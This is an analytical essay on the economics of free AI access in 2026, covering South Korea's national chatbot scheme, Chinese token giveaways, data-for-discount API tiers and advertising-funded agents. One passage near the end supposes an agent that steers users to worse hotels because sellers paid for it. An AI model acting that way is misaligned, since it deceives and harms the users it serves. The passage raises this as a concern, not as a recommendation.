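South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced in July 2026 that it would provide a free chatbot for the whole population by the end of the year. It also plans to give every citizen a personal agent, starting in 2027. On 28 August the ministry chose three groups of companies to run the service. MLex's *SK Telecom, Kakao, KT to lead South Korea's project* (2026) summarises the ministry's official statement. SK Telecom and KT are mobile operators, and Kakao owns the messaging app KakaoTalk. The groups share 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year, with 256 going to the top-ranked group and 128 to each of the other two.

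Each group will offer a chatbot and an agent that finds public services, checks whether a user is eligible and applies on their behalf. The essential functions of both must be free and without usage limits, according to iNews24's *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (2026), which reports on a ministry briefing for applicants. The companies may charge for specialised or advanced features or show advertising in them. They hold the data that users produce, and may use it to improve their services if users consent or if the companies remove personal details.

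The ministry had wanted the trial to begin in September, but the three groups didn't begin closed tests until 16 October, according to Newsway's *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입* (2026). The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the full services are due to open on 15 December. According to a headline in the Busan Ilbo (2026), they perform at 90% of the level of paid versions, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which paid models and which tasks it refers to.

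The government has allocated 250 billion won (about $186 million) a year from 2027, according to Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026). Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, broke down the first year's budget at a press conference that iNews24 transcribed. About 170 billion won is for chips, based on the cost of leasing roughly 2,000 B200s. Each group receives 10 billion won for running costs, and the remaining 50 billion is for expanding the range of agents.

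Each of the three groups is aiming for about 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If they reach 15 million in total and keep them, the state will pay about $1 a month per user, less than a quarter of the price of ChatGPT Go in India. The chips look expensive, though. The budget implies about $7 per chip-hour, compared with the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for older, slower chips in early 2025.

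The government may not need to lease so many chips. Only 51.8% of the 10,104 it had allocated to projects were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites industry sources. That leaves nearly 4,900 idle, more than twice the number in the 2027 budget. Some may be reserved for work that hasn't started, but the rest could serve the public cheaply.

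### What 512 chips can serve

Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated the capacity of 256 B200s, the number each operator would have received if the ministry had chosen two. One chip running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 generates about 10,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per user, one chip can serve 200 people at once, and 256 chips can serve about 51,000. Nam calculated that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day if each person asks four questions a day, answers average 500 tokens, and peak demand is six times the daily average.

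For short chats, all 512 chips could therefore serve about 37 million people. That is more than enough for the launch, since the government estimates that 23 million South Koreans use generative AI.

Nam points out that the estimate depends on the model used. SK Telecom has developed one with 500 billion parameters. If a larger model generated tokens at a fifth of the speed, 512 chips could serve about 7 million people a day. A smaller model would be faster but might fail at the public-service tasks meant to distinguish the scheme.

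Agents would further reduce the number of people the chips could serve. The 50-step task generates 25,000 tokens, against 2,000 for Nam's four daily questions. If everyone set one such task a day, 512 chips could serve about 3 million people even with the 70-billion-parameter model, and fewer once the time spent reading prompts is included. The 2,000 chips budgeted for 2027 could serve at most 11.5 million, about a fifth of the population. This budget could cover an agent for every citizen only if most citizens rarely used it or set it much shorter tasks.

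Heavy use ended several flat-price coding plans, and Nam expects that a free, unlimited service could attract heavy work from people who now pay for AI. The ministry's rule protects only the essential functions, so the companies can limit this work by charging for the features that heavy users want.

### Domestic firms against foreign platforms

The scheme favours South Korean companies by guaranteeing users for domestic models that might otherwise have struggled to attract them. At least half of the AI models in each service must be domestic ones that meet the government's standard for independent development, and at least 30% must be domestic models from other companies. iNews24 reported in August that foreign models may make up no more than 20%. The ministry allows foreign models only for functions that domestic models handle badly, such as difficult reasoning.

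Price alone is unlikely to draw people from foreign services, because ChatGPT and Gemini also have free tiers and most users would save nothing by switching. Kakao's Kim Se-woong acknowledged at the September press conference that large American companies' tools may be hard to beat on performance for now. The three groups are relying instead on their access to customers. SK Telecom will let people use its service by phone call or text message, which could reach those who find apps difficult. KT is working with the search engine Daum, and Kakao has its messaging app.

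Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that the government is considering vouchers and "data dividends", as well as free access, to attract users and encourage competition between the groups. If a data dividend pays people for the information they provide, the state or the companies would in effect be paying them to use the service.

Kim Kyung-man said that from about March 2027 the ministry is likely to divide the chip budget according to how much people use each service. That rewards companies for attracting users, but also for encouraging wasteful use, since the state covers much of the cost. A better measure would be how many people complete a public-service application or give up a foreign service.

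Unlike OpenAI in India, the South Korean government does not need its users to start paying. Support runs until 31 December 2030, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*, and the state could judge it a success if domestic companies had gained enough users and data by then to survive without it. The free service also accounts for a small part of the government's planned AI spending. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate state investment of 4.7 trillion won, nearly 19 times the annual budget of AI for All, to develop a model that can compete with the best open-weight models from China.

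## Token giveaways in China in 2026

In early 2026, Chinese technology companies gave people cash and vouchers to use AI apps that were already free. By the summer, AI companies, banks and a dumpling restaurant were giving away tokens. Over the same months, Z.ai, one of the most generous AI companies, doubled its average price.

### Cash and milk tea for the Lunar New Year

Chinese families give red envelopes of cash at the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February in 2026, and technology companies have long used the holiday for promotions. Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) reports that Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan to promote its AI app Qwen, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for Ernie. Tencent and Baidu gave cash, while Alibaba gave 25-yuan vouchers for takeaway food, cinema tickets and travel ordered through Qwen. ByteDance gave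 away cash and 100,000 prizes, including robots and drones, through its Doubao app, which it promoted during the state broadcaster's New Year gala.

The campaigns probably cost much more than the announced budgets. Morgan Stanley estimated the total at over 8 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). That includes 5 billion for Alibaba's vouchers (200 million orders at 25 yuan each) and 1.5 billion for ByteDance's prizes. For Alibaba, Morgan Stanley assumed that every order used a full voucher. If Alibaba had kept to its budget, the average subsidy would have been 15 yuan an order. But it extended the vouchers several times, eventually to 3 March, so it may well have overspent.

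Very little of this money paid for computing. A 25-yuan voucher is worth about $3.60, while a 50-step agent task costs 67 cents at the list prices of Meta's Muse Spark, and ordering a drink should take far fewer steps. Alibaba was paying people to try an agent, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that the free tea was also meant to get people used to having a chatbot buy things for them. More than half of the 200 million orders were for drinks, including 55 million cups of milk tea. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) reports that nearly half of the orders came from county-level towns, so the vouchers reached well beyond the big cities.

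Estimates of how many users the campaigns attracted differ widely. The table compares Morgan Stanley's daily user figures with those of AICPB, a firm that tracks Chinese chatbots, which Pan and Goh reported for Reuters on 25 February.

| App | Before (Morgan Stanley) | Peak (Morgan Stanley) | Early February (AICPB) | Peak (AICPB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84m | 144.5m | about 25m | over 100m |
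| Qwen | about 17m | 73.5m | under 10m | 30m |
| Yuanbao | about 7m | 40.5m | 20m | 50m |

A third source, Nomura's *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), uses data from the research firm QuestMobile and puts Qwen's daily users at 5.7 million in January and 38 million in February. The February figure is higher than AICPB's peak, so at least one of the two is badly wrong.

The sources agree more about what happened next. Yuanbao lost users fastest once its cash giveaway ran out, and Morgan Stanley found that its user count fell almost to its starting level. Doubao settled above its earlier level. Qwen held on to the most users, and AICPB counted 22 million a day on 21 February. AICPB attributed this to Qwen's usefulness for everyday tasks, but Morgan Stanley warned that people may have stayed because their vouchers were still valid. If Alibaba had spent its 3 billion yuan by then, each extra daily user had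 cost it up to 250 yuan, or about $36.

Morgan Stanley found that the average Qwen user's time in the app fell from 6.3 minutes a day to 3, and concluded that people were coming for the vouchers. That is probably right, but time in the app is a better measure of a chatbot than of an agent, because an agent should quickly complete tasks such as ordering a drink.

Baidu got the least for its money. It announced that monthly users of its Ernie assistant had quadrupled, but Morgan Stanley found that daily users peaked at only 826,000 and were falling despite the promotion. The two figures may cover different products.

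Rivals and regulators both objected to the campaigns. On 6 February, the day Alibaba's campaign began, Tencent's messaging app WeChat blocked the links people were using to share Qwen vouchers. WeChat said the campaign amounted to harassment, according to TRT World (2026). Alibaba extended the campaign the next day.

A week later, on 13 February, the State Administration for Market Regulation summoned seven companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao's instant-delivery service. It told them to curb aggressive promotions and obey the laws on prices and unfair competition, according to Cheng's *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (2026). The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* says only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI promotions. Caixin Global's *Beijing Pressures Internet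 Platforms to Rein In Cutthroat Competition* (2026) records that the regulator had already held talks with food-delivery companies in May and July 2025. Alibaba's vouchers would have worried the regulator because they subsidised both delivered food and an AI app. Alibaba still extended its offers again on 17 February.

### Free tokens for developers

AI companies can reach developers much more cheaply by giving them tokens. In August 2026, Z.ai (called Zhipu AI when it joined China's 2024 price war) offered 100 million tokens to each of 50,000 new users of its coding agent, or up to 5 trillion in all.

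Z.ai gave away far more tokens through GLM-5.3-Flash. Before releasing the model that month, it let developers use it free under the codename "Ox-Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and on the coding agent OpenCode. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that Ox-Alpha handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days and became the most-used model on both platforms. At that rate, developers would have used up the coding offer's 5 trillion tokens in less than 12 hours.

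The cost was probably modest. DeepSeek's accounts for one day in early 2025 imply a cost of about 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. At that rate, the Ox-Alpha trial would have cost about $7 million and the coding offer at most $560,000, or $11 a user. Both figures may be too high, because GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters for each token, about half as many as DeepSeek's V3, and coding agents mostly re-read cached text. But Z.ai is a small company and could not have kept the trial running for long. The $7 million is nearly a quarter of its gross profit on API sales (sales of model access to developers) for the first half of the year.

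Besides publicity, the trial gave Z.ai a test of its new system under load, as it had never before served traffic on this scale entirely from Chinese-made chips. Because Z.ai withheld its name, developers chose the model for its price and performance instead of its maker's reputation. But they couldn't become loyal to a company they couldn't identify, so Z.ai had to reveal its name before it could turn the model's popularity into sales. It then offered the model at a tenth of the price of its earlier GLM-5.2. OpenRouter also makes loyalty harder to build because developers can switch to another company's model without opening a new account.

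Alibaba made its Qwen 3.6 model free on OpenRouter in April, and developers used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in one day. Fast Company interprets the offer as an attempt to win long-term cloud customers while American companies were tightening their limits. At 11 cents per million tokens, that day's use would have cost Alibaba about $170,000, the price of about 46,000 tea vouchers. Alibaba can sustain such offers much longer than Z.ai because its shopping and cloud businesses can cover the loss. However, its AI Labs and Applications segment lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, up from 3.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Your Free AI Tokens Come With a Mystery Tab* (McCallef, 2026).

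### Tokens with a bank card or a plate of dumplings

By summer, other businesses were offering tokens with ordinary purchases. McCallef summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World, published on 4 September, which documented offers from banks, mobile operators and restaurants. The table adds details from TNW's *Chinese banks and carriers have turned AI tokens into rewards* (2026) and *经济学家宋清辉：送Token本质上是AI时代一种新的营销方式* (Song, 2026), a newspaper report that the economist Song Qinghui reposted.

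| Offer | What people get | Who pays for the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China Merchants Bank card | Up to 1.8 billion MiniMax tokens | Not disclosed |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank card | Up to 3 billion Qwen tokens | Not disclosed |
| Kimi card from Agricultural Bank of China | Tokens and agent use for spending, plus a joining gift | Not disclosed |
| China Telecom plan | 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan a month | The customer, at least in part |
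| China Mobile offer | 400,000 tokens for 1 yuan | The customer, at least in part |
| Jingu Yuan, a Beijing dumpling restaurant | 10 yuan of AI credit with a meal | Not disclosed |
| AGI Bar, Beijing | Unlimited DeepSeek V4 Flash over the bar's Wi-Fi | Apparently the bar |
| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | Up to 2 million yuan a year towards a company's token bill | The district government |

The bar can offer unlimited use because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Developers who visited said it ran the model on its own workstation, so it would pay for the machine and the electricity but not for each token. One visitor joked that a day's computing might cost less than a bottle of wine. Customers share the machine, which limits how much they can use.

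The AI company might supply the tokens for bank card promotions free to gain users, or the bank might buy them at a discount. A bank can fund rewards from its card business. But if MiniMax bears the cost of the tokens that China Merchants Bank gives away, its investors are paying for the bank's promotion, because MiniMax lost $293 million on an adjusted basis in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $117 million.

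The largest token counts in these offers are the hardest to interpret. China Merchants Bank's offer of up to 1.8 billion tokens comes as a MiniMax subscription in one of three sizes. MiniMax sells two of its plans, Plus and Max, for 490 and 1,190 yuan a year, and commentators thought the reward was worth about the same as the bank's usual gifts. An employee in Beijing said that few new customers had chosen the AI reward since the card's launch on 12 June, and that most preferred a suitcase, an air fryer or membership of another app. This suggests that Song is wrong to argue that tokens make good gifts because they cost businesses much less than customers think they are worth. One employee's impression is weak evidence, but it is the closest there is to a test of demand, because customers had to give up another gift to get the tokens.

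Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, was more cautious. It launched a card in July with Agricultural Bank of China and American Express, with a joining gift of a plush charm and two months of premium membership. The gift was limited to 1,000 people, who had to spend 5,888 yuan within three months to get it. Moonshot had reason to want new users, since Kimi's monthly users had fallen from 21.7 million in early 2025 to 9.0 million by the end of that year. But it lacked the computing capacity for a generous giveaway, even if the bank paid for the advertising. It stopped accepting new subscribers in the same month as the card's launch because demand for its K3 model was straining that capacity.

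The dumpling restaurant's offer was smaller still. The restaurant had given out more than 3,000 cards by 3 August, according to a blogger cited by the newspaper, so the credit was worth a little over 30,000 yuan (about $4,500) in total. The restaurant is near the telecommunications university where its owner studied, so many customers presumably know what a token is.

Mobile operators mostly sell tokens instead of giving them away. China Telecom's 9.9-yuan plan, which includes DeepSeek V3.2, costs about 15 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek itself charged 28 cents per million tokens of new input to the experimental version of V3.2. The plan is therefore cheap for users who send mostly new text, but heavy agent users, whose input is mostly cached, would save less, if anything. China Mobile's offer costs two and a half times as much per token as China Telecom's.

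Chinese telecom carriers give away tokens mainly to introduce their token plans. China Daily's *Chinese telecom carriers turn AI tokens into mobile-style plans* reports that Shanghai Telecom gave subscribers 25 million tokens two days before China Telecom launched its packages. China Telecom also intends to let customers exchange loyalty points for tokens, which would make free tokens a permanent offer that customers could claim repeatedly.

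In Haizhu, public money pays for part of companies' token bills, and banks have begun to consider token use when they lend. Bank of China had approved only 28 million yuan of these loans, to five companies. A company that uses more tokens may receive both a larger subsidy and a larger loan, whether or not the work is useful. South Korea's plan to allocate chips by use has the same weakness.

### How Z.ai raised prices and gave tokens away

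Chinese AI companies had to choose in 2026 between rationing their chips and winning customers. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) describes this as a price dilemma, in which higher prices protect margins and discourage waste, while lower prices increase use and help lock in customers. Z.ai raised its prices and later gave tokens away.

Z.ai's price rises began when OpenClaw, the agent that also strained Anthropic's subscriptions, pushed demand above what Z.ai could supply. In February 2026 the company raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% and ended discounts on first purchases, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Z.ai published under its former registered name. By March it was charging 83% more for API calls than at the end of 2025. Fast Company reported a further 8% rise on Z.ai's latest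 models in April. These last two increases compound to 98%, close to the 101% rise in the average API price that Z.ai reported in late August.

Z.ai told investors on an earnings call that demand kept growing after the price increases, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the call, *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). This suggests that its existing customers were not very sensitive to price, though a general shortage of compute left them with fewer alternatives.

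Z.ai's gross margin on API sales rose from 3.3% in 2024 to 18.9% in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the 2025 gain to more efficient inference, larger scale and price increases made before the 83% rise, which came too late to affect the 2025 accounts.

The second gain is surprisingly small. If Z.ai had charged 83% more for the same tokens at the same cost, its margin would have risen from 18.9% to about 56%. Z.ai also says its cost per token fell by 80% from the beginning of the year. Timing must explain part of the gap, since some of the price rises and savings came too late to affect the whole half-year. Customers may also have moved to newer models that sell for more but cost more to run, and subscribers on flat plans may have used more of their allowances. In either case, the rise in average price overstates how much more Z.ai earned from a given amount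 of computing.

Higher prices for established customers can help pay for free tokens for new ones. Developers who have built products around Z.ai's models may stay after a price rise because switching would take work. People who have never used the models have no such reason to choose Z.ai, and may not know whether the models are good enough. A free allowance lets them find out and limits how much Z.ai can lose. Cutting the list price instead would also give the discount to customers who were already willing to pay full price.

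The higher Z.ai's margin, the sooner it recovers the cost of free tokens. Suppose 100 million free tokens cost the company $11. A new customer would have to spend $340 to cover that cost at its 2024 margin of 3.3%, but only $46 at a margin of 24.6%. If one recipient in ten became a customer, each customer would have to spend about $460 at the higher margin to cover all ten gifts. That is plausible for a company that runs coding agents every day, but not for a hobbyist.

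Limited computing capacity explains why Z.ai had ended its discounts for first-time buyers in February. When chips were short, every free user would have displaced a paying one. By August, the company was running inference on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and had a model designed to be cheap to serve. It opened its coding subscription to all users in the same month as the giveaways. Competition had also intensified. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among Z.ai's rivals.

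Z.ai also separated its customers by product, recommending GLM-5.3 for long, difficult tasks and the much cheaper Flash for frequent, simpler ones. Customers who need the best model pay more, while those who care most about cost have a reason to stay. Unlike a free allowance, the low Flash price is open to established customers too, so Z.ai risks losing revenue if Flash is good enough for most of their work. The company says Flash already outperforms GLM-5.2, which costs ten times as much.

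Z.ai's growth figures don't yet show whether free users become paying ones. Z.ai reported that token use on its platform had risen more than fortyfold since the start of the year, while the average price doubled. If customers had paid that price for all of those tokens, monthly revenue would have risen about eightyfold, but API revenue in the first half of 2026 was only five times that of the previous six months. Most of the growth in use must therefore have come after June or brought in little money. Free Ox-Alpha traffic may account for much of the growth, if Z.ai counted it. Paying daily users increased sevenfold, but Z.ai announced that figure within weeks of the August giveaways, when many recipients would still have been using their free tokens.

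## Discounts paid for with data or advertising

Z.ai hoped that its free tokens would lead to sales. In other offers, users give the provider data or attention instead of money, starting with the first request.

### Meta's contributor tier

Meta has sold developers the same model at two prices since it launched its coding agent, Muse Code, on 5 August 2026. The contributor tier is much cheaper, but it allows Meta to train on developers' prompts and the model's answers, which Meta does not do on the standard tier. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists both prices for the version released in September.

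| Per million tokens | Standard | Contributor | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.25 | $0.10 | 92% |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | 98.7% |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | 95% |

Agents gain the most from the contributor tier because they mostly re-read cached text. The 50-step task costs 67 cents on the standard tier and about 2 cents on the contributor tier, a discount of 97%.

The discounted tier replaced a free one. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta's July terms let it train on the work of developers who used its models without paying. In August Meta changed "unpaid" to "discounted" throughout that part of the terms. Even a price of a few cents may discourage people from filling the training data with junk.

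In early September, Meta's Alexandr Wang said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing the contributor tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*. Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026) reports that Muse Code subscriptions had contributor mode on by default by mid-October. Later figures will therefore include some people who never changed the setting.

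Meta's discount has not visibly attracted many users. Amplifying found only 568 public code changes credited to Muse Code, which put it 29th of 47 coding agents. The count misses private work and uncredited changes, so actual use is higher.

### What the price gap measures

Tunguz argues that the gap between the two prices shows what the data is worth to Meta. Assuming 30 input tokens for every output token, he estimates that value at $1.24 per million tokens. A company that processes a billion tokens a day would pay an extra $454,000 a year to keep its data private.

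That calculation uses the full price for all input. In the 50-step task, where the model reads most of the input from the cache, the gap is 65 cents over nearly 3 million tokens, or 22 cents per million. At that rate, the same company would pay about $79,000 a year for privacy.

But processing the same text fifty times gives Meta no extra training data. The task contains only about 108,500 tokens of distinct text, so the 65-cent discount works out at $5.95 per million tokens of text that Meta could train on. Whether Meta really gives up 65 cents depends on what the developer would have done without the discount and on how busy Meta's chips are.

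| Situation | What Meta gives up on the task | Per million tokens of distinct text |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would have paid the standard price | $0.65 | $5.95 |
| The developer would not have used Muse Spark, and serving the task costs half the standard price | $0.31 | $2.88 |
| The developer would not have used Muse Spark, and the chips would have been idle | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

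Besides data, Meta gains developers who may later pay the standard price. Its developer guide, *Models*, says the contributor tier "lowers the barrier to entry" for people building prototypes. Because the terms forbid confidential and personal information, a developer whose prototype becomes a product with real customers will usually have to move to the standard tier, where the same task costs 31 times as much. If serving the task costs half the standard price, Meta earns 33 cents on each standard task, enough to cover its loss on one discounted task. Kilo's *Meta Will Cut Your Token Bill 20x. The Price Is Your Prompts* calls the low price a distribution strategy. Kilo sells access to many companies' models, so it has an interest in warning developers against relying on one supplier.

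The evidence for spare capacity is weaker. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* reports that contributors can make 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier, and that the discount has no end date. The limit stops discounted traffic from crowding out full-price customers, but it would still allow almost 2,900 of the 50-step tasks a day, so it mainly constrains companies that serve many users. A supplier that wanted only to fill idle chips would more likely have offered the discount at night, as DeepSeek did.

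Part of the price gap probably reflects what customers will pay for privacy, which can be far more than their data is worth to Meta. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks large companies choose expensive enterprise plans to protect their data, according to InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026). With two tiers, Meta can charge those companies full price and still sell to hobbyists who would never pay it, much as airlines do with business and leisure travellers. The gap therefore doesn't show what the data alone is worth. At most, it suggests Meta expects the data and the new customers together to be worth more than the discount costs.

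### Why records of agents are useful

A coding agent's session often records whether the agent's work was right, which a chat log seldom does. Kilo describes the session as a problem, an attempt and a verdict, because the code compiles or fails, the tests pass or fail, and the developer keeps or rejects the change. These records suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

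Meta already trains on such records. Its announcement of Muse Spark 1.2, quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), mentions "rejection sampled harness trajectories". A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on a task, and rejection sampling means generating many attempts and keeping only the good ones. Meta doesn't need customers for this because it can set the tasks itself. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 wrote some of its successor's programming tasks and graded the solutions.

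Customer data includes things that invented tasks tend to lack, such as untidy code, vague instructions and people who change their minds halfway through. Meta has struggled to get such data elsewhere. In June, after criticism from staff, it paused an internal effort to track how its employees use their computers, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026).

It is uncertain how much training on real sessions improves a model. InternetUA quotes Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source agent Pi, as saying that coding agents improved sharply between April and October 2025 because Claude Code stored its sessions by default and Anthropic trained on them. The dates fit this explanation badly, because Anthropic announced only at the end of August 2025 that it would start training on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who did not opt out.

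Meta's own evidence is no clearer. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says the model is easier to use because of lessons from "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and Meta's developer service. But Muse Code and the contributor tier were four weeks old at the time, so contributors' sessions can have played little part in training the model.

Sessions from customers cost less than worked examples checked by an expert, for which Tunguz reports that specialist firms charge the equivalent of $5 to $50 each. A contributor's 50-step session costs Meta at most 65 cents, but nobody has checked it, and it may be a failure or nearly identical to many others. If Meta could use only one session in twenty, each useful one would cost about $13, which is within the specialists' price range.

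### Free tokens in exchange for data

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, charges nothing for its model Inkling if users let it train on their work. According to the notice on OpenRouter's *Thinking Machines* (2026), the free version works only through an agentic harness, and the company logs prompts and outputs to improve its models. Ordinary chats would be much cheaper to serve, so a company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to exclude them. This restriction is better evidence of the value of agents' records than Meta's price gap is, because the gap has several other explanations.

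Inkling is an open-weight model, so developers who want privacy can run it themselves or pay another host. That limits how much Thinking Machines Lab can ask of its free users. The company can start charging or end the offer by giving notice.

OpenAI was trading tokens for data long before Meta, although Tunguz describes Meta's exchange as unique among model providers. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving some organisations up to 11 million free tokens a day if they shared their prompts and outputs. The offer was due to end in February 2025, but OpenAI extended it to April. It was still running in the autumn of 2026, with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The offer no longer has a fixed end date, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before closing it.

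OpenAI's allowance is much smaller than it sounds. Of the 11 million daily tokens, 10 million are for small models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At Tunguz's ratio of input to output, they are worth about $2.30 a day. The other million, for larger models, wouldn't cover a single 50-step task, which processes nearly three million. Newer customers get a quarter of these amounts, and the free tokens don't cover tool use. OpenAI designed the scheme before agents were common, and the cap gives it more control over its costs than Meta has with an uncapped discount.

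OpenAI also runs up to seven evaluations a week free for organisations that share them. An evaluation is a set of test questions with a way of marking the answers, so it includes the kind of verdict that makes coding sessions useful. The French company Mistral's arrangement is simpler, as it may train on anything people submit to the free mode of its developer service, according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train my artificial intelligence models*.

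### Consent, anonymity and withdrawal

The three main offers differ most in how easily a user can take data back. This comparison uses ConductAtlas's copy of Meta's terms, OpenAI's help page, and Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026).

| | Meta's contributor tier | Free Inkling | OpenAI's free daily tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users agree | By choosing the cheaper model, or by default in a Muse Code subscription | By using the free version | An organisation's owner switches sharing on |
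| What the company does about identity | Separates work from the account before training | Separates sessions from the account and other lasting identifiers | Reduces personal information in training data |
| What users must leave out | Sensitive, confidential and personal information | Personal data and other legally protected information | Sensitive, confidential and proprietary information |
| How users stop | By moving to the standard tier | By no longer using it | By switching sharing off |

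Separating a session from an account does not make it anonymous. Source code often contains names, email addresses and internal web addresses, and a distinctive program can identify its owner even without them. Meta may also use the work for quality and policy reviews before separating it from the account. Meta warns in its terms that a model trained on a contributor's work may produce something identical for someone else.

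Developers can less easily consent to sharing an agent's data than a chatbot's because the agent chooses much of what it reads. Vercel, a cloud company that resells Meta's model, warns that an agent may pick up terminal output and files from neighbouring folders that the developer never meant to submit. A developer who has agreed to leave out confidential information may still send it by accident, and some of that information may belong to colleagues or customers who have not consented. Meta gives developers on the contributor tier no way to exclude particular requests from training, so they have to decide whether to use the tier before the agent starts work.

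Opting out of data sharing mostly protects future work. Switching off contributor mode in Muse Code keeps later sessions out of training, according to Amplifying. Thinking Machines Lab takes a perpetual, irrevocable licence to its users' prompts and outputs. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Privacy Notice* (2026) lets people in some places request deletion or object, but only for personal information, which users were not supposed to submit. The company may also have trouble finding a user's session after separating it from their account. No company can easily remove one person's work from a model it has already trained.

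Large businesses can keep their prompts and outputs from Meta by using its models through an authorised cloud provider, according to a summary by ConductAtlas (2026) of the terms of 2 October. The discounted tier isn't available through those providers.

### Advertising on ChatGPT

Advertising can subsidise more people than data sharing can, because almost anyone can view an ad but few people have work that an AI company would pay to see. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free and Go tiers. It labels the ads and separates them from the answers, and its more expensive plans have no ads. In August it announced that it would extend the ads to India.

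Ads would not have to earn much per question to pay for ordinary chat. By SemiAnalysis' early estimate, someone who asks 20 questions a week costs OpenAI about 31 cents a month. Ads would cover that if each question brought in a little under a quarter of the 1.6 cents Google earned from an average search. That is plausible for questions about hotels or running shoes, but many people use ChatGPT for homework, emails and personal advice, which are worth much less to advertisers. Covering a billion such users would take yearly ad revenue equal to more than a quarter of OpenAI's total 2025 revenue.

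A 67-cent agent task costs as much as Google earns from 42 searches. Meta has one of the world's most successful advertising businesses, so it gives a rough ceiling for ad revenue per user. Kilo puts advertising revenue from Meta's apps at $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Spread over the roughly 3.5 billion people who use them each day, that is about $5.70 a month per person, enough for eight or nine such tasks. A free user who gave an agent one task a day would cost about $20 a month. Ad revenue per person also varies widely between countries, and is much lower in India than in the United States.

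Agents are hard to fund with advertising because their tasks cost money to run and offer few chances to show ads. In a chat, the user looks at the screen to read each answer, so every answer that costs money is also a chance to show an ad. An agent may work through 50 steps while its user is asleep, and the user looks only when setting the task and reading the result. A longer task therefore costs more without adding chances to show an ad.

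Advertisers could pay to influence the agent's choices instead, but an agent that books a worse hotel because the hotel paid for the booking is no longer serving its user's interests. Users can ignore an ad beside an answer, but they may never learn which hotels their agent passed over. A commission on completed purchases, which Meta charges through its personal agent Muse, doesn't depend on anyone seeing an ad, but it still gives the company a reason to favour sellers that pay.

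Meta does not seem to be counting on ads to fund Muse. Nikkei reported that the company would rely on subscribers, according to a headline in Newsquawk's *Meta (META) launches monthly paid subscription plans for Muse code*. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads in its apps, so it would be better placed than OpenAI to put ads in an agent if they worked well there.

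## Meta's Muse and its 100 million free tokens a week

Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with no advertising and a free allowance that few people are likely to exhaust. By October it was available in Canada too. Muse sends emails, books flights, reserves restaurant tables and shops. People give it instructions in its own app, on the web or through WhatsApp.

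### What users get for nothing

Each user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, to hold the agent and the user's data, according to Meta (2026). The agent works in a browser that the user can watch. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or requires the user's approval. When Muse buys something, the payment company Stripe issues a single-use card number, so the agent never handles the user's real card details, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

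Mark Zuckerberg announced the 100 million free tokens in a launch-day post, quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing*. People who need more can buy the $20 or $100 plan. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026) reports that Meta asks for a payment card at sign-up. The card requirement makes it easier to sell subscriptions later and probably discourages people from opening several accounts for more free tokens.

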